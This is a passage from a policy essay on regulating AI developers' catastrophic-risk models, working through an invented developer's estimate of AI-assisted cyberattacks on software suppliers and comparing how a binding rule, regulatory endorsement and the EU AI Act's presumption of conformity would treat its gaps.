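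But waiting also has drawbacks. Each developer can keep choosing its own method and its own meaning for "unlikely", so a regulator that receives five risk models cannot tell which company is the most dangerous or the most careless. Developers also have little incentive to produce evidence that might embarrass them. Some of the missing evidence will get harder to collect, such as data on attacks that do not involve AI. Methods also improve partly through use, which is why the NRC endorsed new PRA standards for trial use.

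Most arguments for waiting concern methods and numbers. A legislature can act before those are settled, because most arguments for acting concern records, access and review. A law could already require more transparent evidence, which is Cotra's own remedy.

Such duties would help reviewers, who can challenge a bad assumption only if someone has written it down. METR could object to the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey because it could see how the company had used the survey. A developer could still meet these duties while relying on a bad assumption, as long as it documented the assumption.

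### What a regulator could enforce today

| Requirement | Enforceable now? | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Record each important assumption, the evidence for it, and what would make the developer reconsider | Yes | Whether each estimate has a source, and whether the developer reopened it when it should have |
| State the uncertainty, and any judgement that affects several steps | Yes, in words where numbers are indefensible | Whether the range reflects the experts' disagreement |
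| Obtain an independent review with unredacted access | Yes, though reviewers are scarce | Whether the reviewers had a stake in the result and saw what they asked for |
| Predict the results of important experiments in advance | Yes, for steps that are safe to test | Whether the developer changed its model when the prediction failed |
| Include every serious route to catastrophe | No | Only whether the developer searched systematically |
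| Keep the estimated risk below a fixed number | No | Only whether the reported figure is below the limit |

Developers should keep the record of assumptions current. Workshop participants generally agreed that developers should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would each be a reason to update it. A rule could list these events and require an update within, say, 30 days of any of them.

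Honest records also create legal risk, because a plaintiff could later use a developer's statement that "we are not confident in this safeguard" as evidence against it. Jackson and colleagues recommend protecting companies that disclose risks in good faith. The protection should cover the disclosure itself and not excuse a developer that identified a serious danger and ignored it.

Independent review needs its own rules. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outsiders to challenge or extend it with their own information. An organisation that helps a developer build its risk model should not later audit it. Reviewers should be free to report what a developer withheld from them, and the developer should not be able to veto their conclusions, as Anthropic could have in October. A detailed account of how to black out a city would help criminals, so the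 regulator and reviewers could see all of it while the public saw the general structure and main conclusions.

For steps with little evidence, regulators could borrow the fallback from banking even though they cannot borrow the backtest. A developer that could not justify its estimate would have to use a cautious default. If the default for an untested safeguard were that it always fails, the blackout figure would rise to

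2 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 outages a year,

ten times the original. The developer could go back to 10% once it had good evidence for it. This would reward testing, although someone would have to choose the defaults, and a default that was too harsh would make the whole model unrealistic.

A fixed limit on total risk would create worse incentives. Suppose the law prohibits releases with an estimated risk above 0.001 catastrophes a year. A careful developer finds ten independent routes to disaster, each with a frequency of 0.0002 a year. These add up to 0.002, so it cannot release its model. A careless competitor with an equally dangerous model spends only an afternoon looking, finds four of the ten, reports 0.0008 and releases its model.

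The NRC can compare an operator's figures with numerical guidelines because it has a PRA standard, decades of failure data, and engineering rules that apply whatever the PRA's results. An AI regulator has none of these yet. A legislature could still state how much catastrophic risk it will tolerate and require developers to explain how their estimates compare, but that comparison alone should not determine whether a release is lawful.

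## One risk model reviewed under three legal routes

The following case shows how much the choice of legal route can matter. The developer, figures, standard and reviewers' findings are all invented.

### The developer's estimate

A developer wants to release its most capable AI model to the public. It has estimated how many severe cyberattacks (those doing more than $1 billion of damage) the AI model would cause each year by helping criminals. The developer is most worried about an attack on a major software supplier, because malicious code in a single update can reach thousands of businesses.

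| Step | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on major suppliers each year | 40 (20 groups, two attempts each) | Published reports and the developer's own monitoring |
| Chance that the attackers get past the AI model's safeguards and obtain useful help | 2% | 400 attacks by paid testers, of which eight succeeded |
| Rise in the chance of breaking in, thanks to that help | 10 percentage points (from 2% to 12%) | An experiment with volunteers |
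| Chance that the malicious code reaches customers before anyone stops it | 25% | Nine experts' best guesses |
| Chance that the damage then exceeds $1 billion | 20% | Past attacks |

The product is

40 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.004 severe attacks a year,

or one in 250 years. The third step counts only the rise in the attackers' chances, so the result leaves out attacks that would have succeeded anyway. The developer's published framework allows a release if the added risk is below 0.01 a year, and on this estimate the AI model passes.

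The layout resembles that of the cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. A developer that compares its result with a fixed limit is relying on the exact number, so it needs to know which estimates could push the result over the limit.

The 2% is the obvious candidate. Chance alone is not the main problem, since eight successes in 400 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. But each tester worked alone for four hours, while a criminal group can keep trying for weeks and buy a working method from another group. If the true figure is 20%, the result also rises tenfold:

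40 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.04 a year.

That is one severe attack in 25 years, four times the developer's limit. The AI model fails if the chance of getting past the safeguards exceeds 5%.

Differences this large also occur in real risk models. Murray and colleagues compared estimates from human experts with estimates from AI models imitating experts, and found that the two could differ by more than a factor of ten on how much AI raised the total risk of one kind of ransomware attack. Their risk models also assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. Making that assumption here would mean replacing the 2% with 100% and reporting 0.2 attacks a year, which is too pessimistic if the safeguards work at all.

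### Twenty requirements at two levels

Suppose a consensus standard for AI risk models has a lower and a higher level. Its requirements serve five objectives: choosing scenarios (1–4), gathering evidence (5–9), using expert judgement (10–12), calculating the result (13–16), and keeping records and supporting review (17–20).

| No. | Subject | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm | Define the harm | Same |
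| 2 | Routes to harm | List routes known from past attacks | Also work forward from the AI model's abilities and backward from the harm |
| 3 | Omitted routes | Give a reason for each omission | Show that the omitted routes would add less than 5% to the total |
| 4 | Steps | Put the steps in order | Estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded |
| 5 | Risk without AI | Use published figures | Adjust them for age and unreported attacks |
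| 6 | Attempts | Use published figures | Add evidence from the developer's monitoring |
| 7 | Help from the AI model | Infer it from benchmark scores | Measure it in an experiment with people |
| 8 | Safeguards | Have testers attack them | Give testers as much time and shared knowledge as real attackers would have |
| 9 | Damage | Place it in a broad band | Estimate the full range |
| 10 | Choice of experts | At least three | At least eight, most of them outsiders |
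| 11 | Questions to experts | Ask for a best guess and reasons | Also ask for a range, then let the experts discuss and revise their answers |
| 12 | AI models in place of experts | Disclose their use | Use them only to check human estimates |
| 13 | Main result | Multiply best guesses or combine bands | Calculate the mean |
| 14 | Shared judgements | List those that affect several steps | Carry them through the calculation |
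| 15 | Sensitivity | Vary the most uncertain estimate | Vary every important assumption and report any that could change the decision |
| 16 | Checks | Recheck the arithmetic | Also explain differences from other models of the same harm |
| 17 | Assumptions | Record each one with its evidence | Also record what would change it |
| 18 | Updates | Before the next release | Within 30 days of important new evidence |
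| 19 | Monitoring | Name someone to watch for misuse | Also state what would lead the developer to withdraw the AI model |
| 20 | Reviewers' access | Summaries, and data on request | Everything, unredacted |

Many of these requirements reflect methods that researchers already use. For broad bands, the committee could start from the scheme in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which has six levels of severity and nine of likelihood. For requirement 11, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a three-point estimate for each quantity and a structured process for consulting experts.

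The committee could not sensibly set the minimum much higher than eight experts, because only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues approached agreed to take part. Discussion between rounds is worthwhile because even good experts make mistakes. One of the nine gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked it.

The regulator decides which level each release needs. For a limited release to 5,000 vetted organisations for three months, the developer must meet at least the lower level of all twenty requirements. For a full public release, the developer must meet the higher level of all twenty.

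### The reviewers' findings

The regulator randomly assigns a team of peer reviewers from an approved list, which is one way Jackson and colleagues mention to avoid conflicts of interest. The developer meets thirteen requirements at the higher level, five only at the lower level, and two at neither level.

| Requirement | Level met | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Omitted routes | Neither | The developer identified theft of the AI model as a route but left it out without giving a reason |
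| 8. Safeguards | Lower | Testers had four hours each and could not share methods |
| 9. Damage | Lower | The developer estimated only the chance of exceeding $1 billion |
| 11. Questions to experts | Lower | The experts gave best guesses without ranges |
| 13. Main result | Lower | The developer multiplied best guesses |
| 14. Shared judgements | Neither | The developer listed none, although one affects two steps |
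| 18. Updates | Lower | The developer plans to update the risk model only before its next release |

The theft matters because thieves with their own copy of the AI model could remove its safeguards. If there is a 1% chance of this in a year, and every criminal group then gets a copy, the omitted route adds

0.01 × 40 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.002 attacks a year,

half as much again as the developer's total.

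The shared judgement concerns the trade in ways around the safeguards. A busy trade would make each attempt more likely to succeed, and would also attract more attempts. Suppose that without such a trade the developer's figures are right, but with one there are 80 attempts a year and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is then 0.004 or 0.08. With equal odds, the mean is

(0.004 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.042 a year.

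Murray and colleagues partly account for shared judgements by drawing all the values for each simulated result from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. Their results also illustrate why the higher level requires a mean. In the ransomware model, the mean of the human experts' distribution exceeded three-quarters of the simulated results because a few very bad outcomes raised it.

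### If the standard is a binding rule

Under a binding rule, the developer would commit seven violations with a full release. It would commit two even with a limited release, because it has not met requirements 3 and 14 at either level.

The developer can fix those two within days by explaining why it left out theft and listing the shared judgement. The limited release is then lawful. The full release will take longer, since the developer has to test the safeguards again and go back to the experts. In the study by Murray and colleagues, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a risk model with ten uncertain quantities, and the process took weeks or months.

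One of the seven gaps, the lack of an estimate of the full range of damage, would suit an exemption. The developer's decision depends only on whether the damage exceeds $1 billion, so producing that estimate would cost money without changing the decision. If the rule allows exemptions for hardship without a compensating benefit, as the nuclear regulation on codes does, the agency should grant one.

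The agency can ask for whatever it needs to check the twenty requirements, including the testers' logs and the unredacted risk model. It has to prove each violation, and the reviewers' report contains much of the evidence. For the omitted route, the agency only has to point out that the developer gave no reason for leaving it out. A violation involving the safeguards is harder to prove, because the agency needs evidence of how long real attackers would keep trying and what they would share.

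The developer could appeal a fine or a refused exemption. A US court would usually ask whether the agency had acted lawfully and explained its decision reasonably, and would not rebuild the risk model. The developer's best argument would be that the wording "as much time and shared knowledge as real attackers would have" is too vague to enforce.

The rule could easily fail to stop a dangerous release. For the limited release, the developer could satisfy requirement 3 by writing that theft is unlikely because its security is good. For the full release, it could meet all twenty requirements, report a risk of 0.042 a year and raise the limit in its own framework.

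The rule could also be too strict. Unless the agency could vary the penalty, releasing the AI model with an inadequate update plan would be punished as severely as releasing it with an unrealistic safeguard test. A sensible agency would concentrate on the safeguards, but a cautious one might pursue the violations that were easiest to prove.

### If the regulator endorses the standard

Now suppose that the agency has endorsed the standard in guidance and the developer needs the agency's approval, as a nuclear operator often does, before it can release the model. When the agency's staff reviewed the standard, they noticed the weakness in requirement 3 and added an exception. It requires a rough estimate for every omitted route, even at the lower level, so a sentence about good security is no longer enough.

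The developer applies for a full release and tries to justify its seven gaps, using sensitivity studies where it can, as a nuclear operator would.

| Gap | What the developer does | Result | Below 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Explains that the decision depends only on the $1 billion threshold | 0.004 | Yes |
| Updates | Promises to update within 30 days of important new evidence | 0.004 | Yes |
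| Questions to experts | Varies the 25% estimate from 10% to 50% | 0.0016 to 0.008 | Yes |
| Omitted route | Adds theft of the AI model | 0.006 | Yes |
| Safeguards | Raises the 2% to 20% | 0.04 | No |
| Main result and shared judgements | Calculates the mean of the two cases | 0.042 | No |

All the gaps that fail depend on how well the safeguards would hold up against determined criminals, so the agency's staff can spend most of their time on that question. They ask how the developer chose its testers and request a new test in which 20 teams have two weeks each and can share what they learn. Three of the 20 teams get through. With a 15% chance of success, the risk is 0.03 a year, so the staff refuse the full release.

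That need not be the end of the case. When a PRA does not cover everything a decision requires, the NRC's guide mentions options such as extra safety measures, or limiting the change to what the model covers. The developer could ask for the limited release instead. If vetting leaves only two criminal groups with access, making four attempts a year, the risk is

4 × 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.003 a year.

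Adding 0.002 for theft gives 0.005, half the developer's limit. The agency could approve this while the developer strengthens the safeguards and corrects its calculation. In a follow-up review, the NRC expects reviewers to check every applicable requirement under any objective that previously had a finding. The AI reviewers would therefore recheck requirements 13 to 16 together. This makes sense because correcting one part of a calculation can introduce a mistake in another.

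The developer has the burden of proof throughout, because it needs the agency's approval. It could appeal the refusal, but would struggle to persuade a court that the agency was unreasonable when the developer's own sensitivity study had put the risk above the limit. It could also argue that the agency was treating voluntary guidance as a rule, but that argument is weak here because the staff considered the developer's evidence and asked for more.

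The agency's most likely mistake is to accept the justifications one at a time. The uncertain expert estimate raises the risk to at most 0.008 a year, and the theft raises it to 0.006, so each looks harmless on its own. But if the experts' 25% should be 50%, the risk from theft also doubles. Together they give 0.008 + 0.004 = 0.012 a year, which exceeds the limit even if the safeguards are as good as the developer thinks. The agency should therefore require a test that combines the gaps.

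### If the standard gives a presumption of conformity

For the European route, suppose CEN and CENELEC have adopted the standard and the Commission has cited it, but the Commission has decided that meeting only the lower level gives no presumption of conformity for a full release. The developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing its AI model.

Article 40 of the AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, applies the presumption of conformity to AI models that meet cited standards "or parts thereof". The developer would claim the presumption for the thirteen requirements it meets at the higher level. For the other seven, it would have to show by other means that it complies with *Article 55* (2024), and could submit the same sensitivity studies it would have given a US agency.

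This division is not clear-cut, because the Act imposes one general duty to assess systemic risk rather than twenty separate duties. The developer would argue that the Commission must presume its break-in experiment adequate because the experiment meets requirement 7. The Commission would reply that a good experiment does not fix a total that omits theft and treats related estimates as independent. Both arguments are reasonable. The best solution would be to specify, in the annex that links the standard to the Act, that a developer can claim the presumption for the final estimate only if it meets every requirement on which the estimate depends.

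The AI Office could ask for the testers' logs and run the two-week test itself. If three of 20 teams got through, the Office would have good grounds to ask for better safeguards or a restriction on the release. The developer could challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The delay is risky because the AI model is already in public use. If the true rate is 0.03 severe attacks a year and the argument lasts six months, there is about a 1.5% chance of a severe attack in that time. The Commission can act faster if it is worried enough, but it first has to find the problem.

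A mistake in one of the thirteen accepted requirements could be harder to deal with. Suppose the volunteers in the break-in experiment attacked an unusually well-defended replica, and the AI model's help really raises the chance of breaking in by 40 percentage points instead of 10. With the rest of the original calculation unchanged, the risk becomes 0.016 a year.

The Commission would have to rebut the presumption for requirement 7, and the developer could point to a recital in Mishcon's *Article 40* that says harmonised standards are normally expected to reflect the state of the art. An agency that had endorsed the standard could ask for a better experiment, though its staff might miss the problem while concentrating on the safeguards. Under a binding rule, the developer would have complied with requirement 7, and the agency might have no remedy until it changed the rule or used an emergency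 power.

### What outsiders could see, and how the routes compare

None of the three routes automatically makes the risk model public, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets. Even if the regulator withheld the testers' methods, the public could see the five steps, the reviewers' seven findings and that the decision depends on whether attackers succeed more than 5% of the time.

The regulator could also publish a list of what it had withheld. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table for the invented developer might show that the AI Office had repeated the safeguard test but withheld the methods that worked. Readers would then know what evidence they lacked, though they still could not check the result.

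The routes also differ in how quickly regulators could adopt better methods. If researchers found that a two-week test was too short, an agency using endorsement could ask the next applicant for a longer one before revising its guidance. Under a binding rule or a presumption, the existing text would still protect developers that met it, unless it was flexible enough to cover the new method.

| | Binding rule | Endorsement with exceptions | Presumption of conformity |
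|---|---|---|---|
| Binding effect | Missing the required level breaks the law | The general duty binds, and the developer must justify any gap | The standard is voluntary, but a gap costs the developer the presumption |
| Exceptions | The agency sets conditions in the rule and can grant exemptions if the law allows | The agency can rewrite or add requirements in its guidance | The Commission can withhold the presumption from particular clauses or uses |
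| Alternative methods | Only with permission | Yes, if the developer persuades the agency | Yes, though the developer must show that they are adequate |
| Speed of revision | Often years, or about four months for uncontroversial changes | Potentially months, but the NRC still relies on a 2009 edition | Usually years for a new standard, though citation can be quick |
| Depth of review | Checks each requirement but may go no further | Deep on disputed assumptions, light on what reviewers accepted | Focuses on the gaps, unless the Commission has evidence to rebut the presumption |
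| Public access | The standard must be reasonably available, perhaps for a fee | The agency's exceptions are public, but the standard may cost money | The Commission cannot withhold a cited standard to protect sales |
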